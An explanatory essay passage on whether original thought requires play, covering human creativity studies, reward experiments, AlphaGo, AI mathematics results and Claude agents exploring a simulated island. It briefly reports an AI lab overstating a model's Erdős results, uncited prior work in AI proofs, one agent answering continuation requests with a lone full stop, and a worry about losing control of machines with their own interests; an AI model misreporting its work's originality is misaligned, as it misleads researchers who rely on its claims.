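Researchers who study pretend play still have a reason to expect some connection with creativity. In *Pretend Play and Creative Processes*, Russ and Wallace (2013) write that the two use many of the same abilities, such as flexible thinking, taking another person's perspective and making broad associations. They add that children vary in which processes they use and how they use them, and they think this is one reason the research is so scattered. A single test that asks people to list uses for an object would measure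 only some of these processes.

In *The Origins of Creativity* (2014), the philosophers Elizabeth Picciuto and Peter Carruthers suggest that childhood pretence evolved partly because it gives practice in creative thinking. A child who uses a banana as a telephone has to ignore its obvious use, think of something else it could be, and work out that she should then hold it to her ear and wait for somebody to answer. Picciuto and Carruthers think creative adults go through the same steps when they set aside the obvious idea, come up with another and explore it.

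The account would explain why make-believe might matter more than other play. It also fits the finding that children pretend logically. Preschoolers who pretend that a toy pig has rolled in mud, for instance, clean only that pig. But the fact that two activities use the same abilities does not show that doing one improves those abilities for the other. A person may both run and dance because her legs are already strong. The evidence that could show an effect of practice comes largely from the experiments and correlations that Lillard and colleagues found weak.

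### Playful people

The biologist Patrick Bateson put more weight on mood than on pretence. In *Play, Playfulness, Creativity and Innovation* (2014), he distinguishes play in general from "playful play", which comes with a cheerful mood that makes people and animals behave more flexibly. A professional footballer playing in a cup final, for example, is seldom playful. Bateson thinks playful play can get an animal out of a local optimum, like the mediocre drone where the composer got stuck.

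He also separates creativity, meaning having a new idea, from innovation, meaning changing how things are done. People who are good at one are often poor at the other. De Mestral, the inventor of Velcro, was unusual in doing both.

Much of Bateson's evidence is anecdotal. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin's effect on bacteria, said that he played with microbes. Richard Feynman, bored with physics, decided to play with it again regardless of its importance, and good work followed. James Watson wrote that he and Francis Crick had only to build molecular models and "begin to play" to find the structure of DNA. Such stories show that playful people can do first-rate work, but not how many playful scientists discovered nothing or how many serious ones made discoveries.

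Bateson and Daniel Nettle ran an online survey of 1,536 people. Those who described themselves as playful also tended to say they came up with new ideas, and they thought of more uses for a jam jar and a paper clip. The second result is more valuable because it doesn't depend on people's opinion of their own creativity. But in a sample of that size even a weak link would be statistically significant, and the survey can't show whether playfulness produces ideas, having ideas makes people playful, or both come from a confident and cheerful temperament.

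The number of uses a person lists is also a limited measure of creativity. The psychologist E. Paul Torrance divided creativity into fluency, flexibility and originality, and a long list of ordinary uses shows only fluency. The definition of creativity used here requires value as well, and a person can list many uses for a jam jar that are worthless.

Bateson's animal examples have a similar gap. Chimpanzees can fit sticks together to reach food, and rooks can drop pebbles into a tube to raise the water level and bring a worm within reach. He suggests that they may have learned what sticks and stones do while playing with them when young. In a small experiment in 1945, a chimpanzee that had had the chance to play with sticks solved a problem that others without that experience failed. This explanation is plausible, but practice with sticks for any other reason might have worked as well.

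### Working for a reward

If people are most inventive when they do something for its own sake, paying them might make them less inventive. The psychologist Teresa Amabile has done the best-known research on this. In *Motivation and Creativity* (1985), she asked 72 writers to compose a short poem. Some then spent a few minutes ranking reasons for writing that had to do with money, fame or approval, while others ranked reasons to do with enjoyment and self-expression. All of them then wrote a second poem. Poets who judged the work rated the first group's second poems as less creative. Nobody had paid or promised these writers anything, so merely thinking about rewards seems to have made their poems less creative.

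In another study by Amabile and colleagues, all the children used an instant camera and then told a story. Some could use the camera only if they promised to tell the story afterwards, while for the others the camera was just one of the activities. The children who had made the promise told less creative stories.

Amabile also asked 23 professional artists for samples of their commissioned and uncommissioned work. Judges who did not know which was which found the commissioned pieces less creative but technically just as good, perhaps because clients had asked for less interesting work. Artists tended to produce more creative commissioned work when they felt the commission enabled them to do something interesting. Amabile later accepted that rewards can support creativity when they inform or enable people without making them feel controlled.

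These studies come closer than the experiments on play to testing the composer's two figures. In earlier work by Amabile, women who expected experts to judge their collages made less creative ones, unless the instructions told them exactly what the judges would look for. Expecting to be judged can therefore reduce creativity, but the composer was her own judge, and being watched by someone else may be more distracting than asking oneself whether a sound is useful.

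Other researchers have produced originality by rewarding it. Bateson describes an experiment from the 1960s in which trainers rewarded rough-toothed dolphins only for doing something they had not done before. The dolphins produced more and more new behaviour, including patterns nobody had trained. The psychologist Robert Eisenberger argued from experiments on people that rewards reduce creativity only when people do not have to be creative to earn them.

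A 2012 meta-analysis supports much of this. *Rewards and Creative Performance*, by Kris Byron and Shalini Khazanchi, combined the results of 60 studies of children and adults. Rewards for being creative tended to increase creativity, especially when people had more choice and received positive feedback about the task. Rewards for merely finishing a task, or for performing well in general, slightly reduced creativity. The children with the camera fit this pattern, since they earned their reward by telling any story at all.

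People can respond to a reward for creativity only if they have some idea of what the judge will count as creative. They can easily form one when the task is to write a poem or list uses for an object. The argument for play concerns work so new that no judge would recognise its value in time to reward it, and the results don't cover such work.

Amabile's results are not evidence against utility maximisers, because a writer's utility depends on what she prefers, which may differ from what other people offer her for the work. If thinking about money makes poems worse, a maximiser who wants good poems should avoid thinking about money.

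### Paying people to risk failure

The timing of a reward can also encourage exploration. Florian Ederer and Gustavo Manso tested this in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013). Each participant ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, prices and recipe. Participants began with a note from the previous manager describing a strategy that made a reasonable profit. A much better strategy required a different location and recipe, but participants were likely to lose money while looking for it.

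One group of participants received a fixed wage, a second received half their profits from all 20 periods, and a third received half their profits from the last ten only. By the end, about 80% of the third group were selling in the best location, compared with about 60% of those on a fixed wage and about 40% of those whose pay depended on every period. In a further test, the threat of being fired halfway through for poor profits discouraged exploration, and a promise of severance pay restored some of it.

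A calculating maximiser would also respond to the same difference. When the composer gave a new method only a 2% chance of success, 20 evenings were too few to make up for what she would lose by trying it. If only the last ten evenings counted, trying it on the first would lose her nothing and raise her total by 2 on average, so she would try it without having become any more playful.

Ederer and Manso's participants did not have to be playful either. They explored because early failure cost them little under the contract. This counts against the premise that only play supplies enough variation. However, the participants were choosing among lemonade stand locations and recipes that the experimenters had already put into the program, and they did not need to think of selling anything else. In Boden's terms, the experiment offers evidence about exploring a space of options but not about transforming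 one.

An employer who wants new ideas can design a contract like this one, which does not penalise ten bad periods, but she must first believe that exploring is worthwhile. Someone whose teachers have convinced her that electronic music is worthless would not reward herself for trying it. Nguyen's case for playfulness was about beliefs of that sort, and the lemonade experiment does not weaken it.

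### The experiment nobody can run

Almost all this research tests whether people are more creative with some play, or some kind of motive, than without it. To show that original thought needs play, researchers would have to find people who never play and check whether they ever have an original thought. A child who coloured pictures while others played with paper clips had been playing all her life, so if she did as well as the others on the test, her earlier play might explain it.

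Scientists have gone further with rats, depriving some of play while they were young. In one experiment that Bateson describes, some young rats grew up in pairs, some alone, and some alone except for an hour of play fighting a day. As adults, the rats that had not played stayed motionless for much longer after another rat attacked them. The daily hour of play fighting was enough to prevent this. The rats without play were otherwise no more fearful than the rest, so the damage seems to have been specific to fights with other rats. Freezing after an attack is very different from failing to have ideas, and ethics committees would not allow the same experiment on children.

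Researchers can study children who play less than usual because they are poor, ill or under stress, but those conditions could also harm the children's thinking directly. Bateson reports that undernourished boys in West Bengal played less vigorously than well-fed ones. If such boys later proved less inventive, hunger would be as good an explanation as lack of play.

A single clear case of original work without play would refute the claim that play is necessary, and such a case should be easier to find than proof of the claim. The trained dolphins come close, since they invented new movements for a reward, but Bateson also considers dolphins among the most playful animals. Creative adults raise the same difficulty because they played as children. The claim that play is needed at the moment of discovery is stronger, and two examples count against it: de Mestral's years of deliberate work on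 his fastener, and a lemonade seller who finds a better place to sell because her contract lets her fail. Experiments on people are unlikely to refute the weaker claim that a creative mind must have played at some time in its life.

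## What machines trained by reward have produced

Unlike creative adults, machines never had a childhood in which to play. If a machine trained to score well on some measure does original work, that looks like evidence that optimisation can produce creativity without play.

Training by reward may produce a program that calculates expected utilities, one that follows habits, or a mixture of the two, and language models choose consistently in some settings but not in others. Original work by such a machine therefore would not show that the machine is a maximiser. It is evidence mainly about whether original thought needs play.

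### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where good players seldom put one so early. Commentators at first suspected a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated that a human player had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing the move. AlphaGo won that game, and won the match four to one.

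AlphaGo learned what people tend to play from about 30 million positions in human games. DeepMind then had it play against versions of itself, rewarded it for winning, and trained another network to estimate who would win from any position. During a match, AlphaGo looked ahead from the moves people were more likely to play and spent more time on those that led to better positions. It could therefore choose move 37 even though it rated the move as one people hardly ever play.

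Of the machines in this section, AlphaGo comes closest to a calculating maximiser. If a win has a utility of 1 and a loss 0, the expected utility of a move is the chance of winning after it. But AlphaGo examined only a small sample of the ways each game could continue, so it could only estimate that chance.

The move surprised experts and helped to win the game. In Boden's terms it was exploratory, because the rules and the aim of Go stayed the same. AlphaGo may have owed its sense of which moves to consider to human games, but its successor AlphaZero found new openings without studying any. AlphaZero's designers added random noise to its choices during training so that it would sometimes try moves it would otherwise have ignored. The noise supplied unguided variation, and the reward for winning determined what survived. Like Nguyen's boxer who fights only for the money, AlphaZero took part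 in games without playing. It is a good counterexample to the premise that only play supplies enough variation, at least for problems where a machine can make millions of attempts and each attempt can be reliably judged a success or failure.

### Open problems in mathematics

Research mathematics is a harder test because nobody can practise on an unsolved problem by solving it a million times. In May 2026 OpenAI published a disproof of a conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can form five such pairs if they make two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős thought that even in the best arrangements, the number of pairs would grow only slightly faster than the number of points. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the disproof turned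 up while the company was evaluating an unreleased model.

Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution to an Erdős problem that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to that problem. Within a few days, related techniques led to solutions of other important problems. On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten more results from an unreleased model called Astra. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told the magazine that such models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

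OpenAI supplied proofs of the ten results in a form that Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, could verify. As SiliconANGLE (2026) explained the next day, a proof either passes or fails, so nobody has to trust the model. But a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem. Suppose the composer wanted a proof that no tune has a certain property, and the formal definition of "tune" accidentally excluded every real tune. Lean would accept the proof, but she would have learned nothing about real tunes. A mathematician also has to judge whether a result matters. None of the ten had been through peer review at that point.

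Lean can't check whether a proof is original either. Experts who read the nearly 250-page paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it, although OpenAI had said there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. OpenAI had made a worse mistake in October 2025, when its vice president of science, Kevin Weil, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who maintains the standard list of these problems, pointed out that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. The August proofs can still be valuable and original, since combining familiar ideas is one of Boden's three kinds of creativity, but some of the credit belongs to the people who had those ideas.

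OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 a problem. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without finding a solution. That number matters because ten successes in twenty attempts would be a very different result from ten in a thousand.

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, introduced a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems, all open in August 2026. Their statements are already written in Lean, so a model cannot succeed by proving a more convenient statement. Bloom picked them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AIs with a budget of $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

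Epoch AI (2026) has since listed 17 of the 68 as solved, but the list includes every solution, whether or not AI was involved. None of the models tested could have memorised the answers, because their published training cut-offs all predate the first solution.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from another unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that the results without one could contain errors. Deciding which manuscripts matter will take mathematicians much longer than it will take Lean to check the formal proofs.

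Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) treats the unit-distance result as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. That seems right, and a score of 3% doesn't count against it, because few mathematicians would solve even one of Bloom's 68 problems in the 72 hours each model gets.

### What people and chance contributed

Optimisation did not produce these results alone. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, which includes a great deal of mathematics. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, write the probability that such a model gives to a text as

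p(x) = Π_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1})

Here x is the text, T is its length in tokens (words or parts of words), and x_t is the token in position t. Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, and Π means that these probabilities are multiplied. If the first token of a two-token answer has probability 0.5, and the second has probability 0.1 given the first, the answer has probability 0.05. The model writes by drawing each token at random according to these probabilities, so it may approach the same proof differently on different attempts. Later training by reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that people or checking programs reward.

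Nobody has repeated the mathematical work with one of these ingredients removed. Learning to predict text is also optimisation, but its aim is to match what people wrote, and those people had played. Someone who thinks original thought needs play could therefore argue that the models depend on the results of other people's play. That is a fair reply about the mathematics, but it doesn't explain AlphaZero.

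People also chose the problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes a claim that two other models, Sol and Fable, have since proved one of the ten results in ordinary chats. (The result is that there are "nonsofic" groups, which, roughly speaking, finite rearrangements cannot approximate.) thezvi concludes that often the only barrier to a result is that nobody has asked the right question. The later models did have an advantage, since whoever asked them already knew that the problem had a solution. But if thezvi is right, people who pose good questions do part of the original work. Franceschelli and Musolesi quote Einstein and Leopold Infeld, who wrote that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it.

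### Whether reward narrows what a model produces

Heylighen predicted that making a language model serve a single measure would make it less creative, and research on reinforcement learning offers a partial test. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They measured how many problems a model solved at least once in a given number of attempts. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given many.

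Invented figures for two problems show how this can happen:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 20% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average share solved with 1 attempt | 11% | 45% |
| Average share solved with 200 attempts | 99% | 50% |

Reward can act only on answers that the model produces. If the model never solves a problem during training, nothing makes the solution to that problem more likely, and as the methods it uses most become more probable, the others become less so. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training mostly made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, without giving them new ones.

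Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They argue that a model given hundreds of attempts can reach a right answer by bad reasoning. Someone who guesses at random among 1,000 possible answers has a 63% chance of hitting the right one within 1,000 tries. When they counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, the trained model kept its lead on competition mathematics even with many attempts.

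In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer than usual, on more varied tasks, and took steps to keep its output from narrowing. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the original failed at no matter how many times it tried. The gains were largest where the original had been weakest. On some mathematical tests where the original was already strong, they too found that training did not expand the range of problems the model could solve. Reinforcement learning can therefore narrow a model's output, but the extent depends on the tasks, the length of training and what developers do to prevent it.

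These studies used problems with right answers, whereas *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on open-ended requests. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, nearly all the answers described time as a river or, less often, as a weaver. The answers give little evidence of originality, but their similarity doesn't show that reward was to blame. The models' developers also trained them on much of the same writing, which very often describes time as a river. To separate the effect of reward from that of shared writing, researchers would have to compare each model's answers before and after reinforcement learning.

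### Thirty hours without a task

Cloos and colleagues left thirteen agents, each using the model Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island where they had to find their own problems. Each agent received written descriptions of its surroundings and could walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw things. The island had twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and raised platforms, the tallest of which was called the Spire. Throwing the rock hard enough produced extra cubes, but the agents had to discover this themselves. Every hour the island was reset and the agent started again with only the notes and programs it had saved. Whenever an agent stopped, an automatic message asked it to go on doing whatever it wanted.

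One agent spelled its name in cubes, set up ten cubes as bowling pins, and built a heart in memory of a ring it had thrown into the sea. Another laid out figures on the ground in 25 consecutive sessions, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat. A third recorded fifty cycles of juggling two blocks, then noticed that all fifty had taken 2.4 seconds, although a single throw needed about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. It had been grabbing most of the blocks just after letting go of them. It cancelled its record and tried again under stricter rules.

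The agents then attempted four set tasks, with an hour for each. Thirteen new agents, identical except that their notes were blank, attempted the same tasks.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
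| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | About the same | About the same |

Twelve cubes are enough for only two towers of five, so an agent that built more must have discovered the rock trick. The model itself never changed, so everything the experienced agents had learned was in their notes. When Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of the rock trick from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other tasks stayed the same.

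Six agents (seven by a separate count of what they recorded) also discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump keeps the speed of the jump and flies much higher. One tested the idea by predicting, correctly, that a block thrown during a fall would not go as high. Another took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the Spire after the researchers erased the technique from its notes. Cloos and colleagues hadn't known about the effect. The coding model they had asked to write the island's program had added it without instructions to do so.

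The notes also preserved mistakes. One agent wrote that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. Its towers grew taller after the researchers deleted this belief from its notes. Two of the experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, shorter than any newcomer's.

The agent that made the anchor and the butterfly recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing. It never got onto a raised platform in thirty hours, although other agents repeatedly jumped onto them. Nguyen recommends playfulness as insurance against false beliefs like this one, but this agent played for most of its time and never gave up the belief. It kept trying new figures and had no reason to retry the jump.

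### What the comparison leaves out

The newcomers had spent no time on the island. Cloos and colleagues did not include a group that spent thirty hours practising towers and throws, or one that spent thirty hours exploring under instructions to learn as much as possible. Their results are therefore good evidence that an agent can learn useful things from activities it chooses for itself, but no evidence that it learns more from play than from the same amount of directed work.

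One newcomer mixed goal-directed work with play during its hour. It built two towers, noted that this was the maximum with twelve blocks, and considered its goal met. With time left, it looked for interesting things it hadn't tried and set itself the "fun challenge" of climbing up to fetch the rock. After putting the rock down, it noticed a new cube. It threw the rock to see whether more would appear, and ended up with five towers and a plan for a sixth. Because it thought it had finished, it was free to explore, and so it discovered that it could build more. A directed agent that suspected it could make more cubes might have found the trick sooner, but this one had no such suspicion.

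Telling the agents that they were curious and easily bored may have mattered less than it seems. The five agents that were not told this, and that also had shorter instructions, took up about the same range of activities. That is a small sample, and the tests of skill covered only the main thirteen agents. Five agents using GPT-5.5 and five using Kimi K2.6 were given the description but did far fewer kinds of things, so the choice of model seems to matter more than the description.

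Cloos and colleagues also found that without the hourly resets, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, so some of the variety may come from the resets. They argue that memorised examples can't explain how the agents learned about a world they had never seen. That argument holds for the throwing technique but is much weaker for bowling, because the games came from human culture.

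These agents ran on models that developers had trained partly by reward, but nobody was rewarding them on the island. Optimisation can therefore produce agents that play, at least in their behaviour. This doesn't show that a maximiser can play, because nobody knows whether these agents were maximising anything.

### Whether the product is enough

Brainard, in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, argues that making new and valuable things isn't enough for creativity. An oyster makes beautiful new pearls, as the philosopher Berys Gaut points out, but nobody thinks oysters are creative. Brainard also accepts Gaut's principle that someone who is being creative can't know beforehand both exactly what she will make and how. She imagines two carpenters who each build a fine dollhouse. One follows a plan from a book and only wants to finish a commission, while the other works it out as she goes,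 partly because she wants to see what she can make.

Only the second is creative, and Brainard thinks her curiosity is essential to that. By curiosity, Brainard means being motivated to seek knowledge, understanding or something similar. She thinks creativity also requires agency, in the sense that the work must show what its maker stands for. ChatGPT wrote a funny sonnet about cheese when she asked for one, but she doesn't think this shows that ChatGPT appreciates cheese. She argues that a model pursues nothing until someone tells it to, and that it doesn't matter to the model whether it learns anything.

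Brainard wrote in 2023 about ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E 2 and made no claims about later systems. Some of her evidence is out of date. She cited a report that GPT-4 had nothing like a scratchpad for intermediate steps, but current models can reason at length before they answer. The island agents also investigated things without being told to. After unexpectedly reaching a high ledge, one agent removed a block it had used and tried again, to work out how much height it needed.

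Brainard borrows a test from the philosopher Lani Watson, who says someone shouldn't be called curious about a subject if she turns down information she could get without effort. The agent on the ledge passes easily, since it went to some trouble for the information. But Brainard would still ask whether the answer mattered to the agent, and its behaviour can't settle that. The same doubt applies to a machine with a built-in reward for learning.

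The example of the carpenters is less convincing than it looks, because the curious carpenter also lacks the plan that the incurious one has. A third carpenter might find dollhouses dull but, having lost the plan, improvise a beautiful dollhouse because she needs the fee. Many people would call her work creative. If they are right, curiosity often leads to creative work but isn't part of what makes it creative. Even if Brainard is right, her condition doesn't require play, because a mathematician desperate to know whether a conjecture is true can be as curious as anyone while working towards the answer as efficiently as she can.

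Brainard doubts that machines will make creative scientists unnecessary, because science aims at explanation as well as prediction. Her example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins without explaining why they fold as they do. This objection applies less to the mathematical results, because mathematicians can read a proof and use its methods elsewhere.

Franceschelli and Musolesi distinguish functionalist creativity, which depends only on whether the product is new, surprising and valuable, from ontological creativity, which depends on how the product came about, including the maker's motives and her relationship with the people around her. They think agents built on language models have limited functionalist creativity. Their work can be combinational or exploratory but not transformational, because they work between the examples they have seen or extend them, without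 adding a new dimension. A composer who writes a tune halfway between two old ones, or one faster than any before it, is doing what they think a model can do. Making music from recordings of street noise adds a new dimension, because a list of notes no longer describes the piece.

Franceschelli and Musolesi reason that a model stays within what people already do because it chooses each step according to probabilities learned from human language. But a model can combine familiar steps into a sequence that nobody has written, and reinforcement learning can make unusual steps more likely. Franceschelli and Musolesi allow an exception for training that pushes a model away from human patterns. AlphaGo learned from human games and still chose a move that it rated as very unlikely for a human. Their argument from results is stronger. They would count a new kind of geometry as transformational, but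 not the solution to an existing problem, however hard. They also admit that nobody has a good general test for transformational creativity, and that there may never be one.

Franceschelli and Musolesi find three things missing for ontological creativity: an interest in the task for its own sake, lasting learning from experience, and intentions and a personality of the agent's own. The island agents' notes partly provide lasting learning, though Franceschelli and Musolesi would say that the same unchanged model is still reading them. They also say that an agent cannot refuse to respond. One island agent, resting at the edge of a spiral galaxy it had built from blocks, answered repeated requests to continue with a single full stop each time.

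Franceschelli and Musolesi are not sure that anyone should try to give machines a real interest of their own. They think the approximation that curiosity rewards already provide is useful. A machine with a real interest might choose tasks it enjoyed that were useless to everyone else, and they worry that people could lose control of it.
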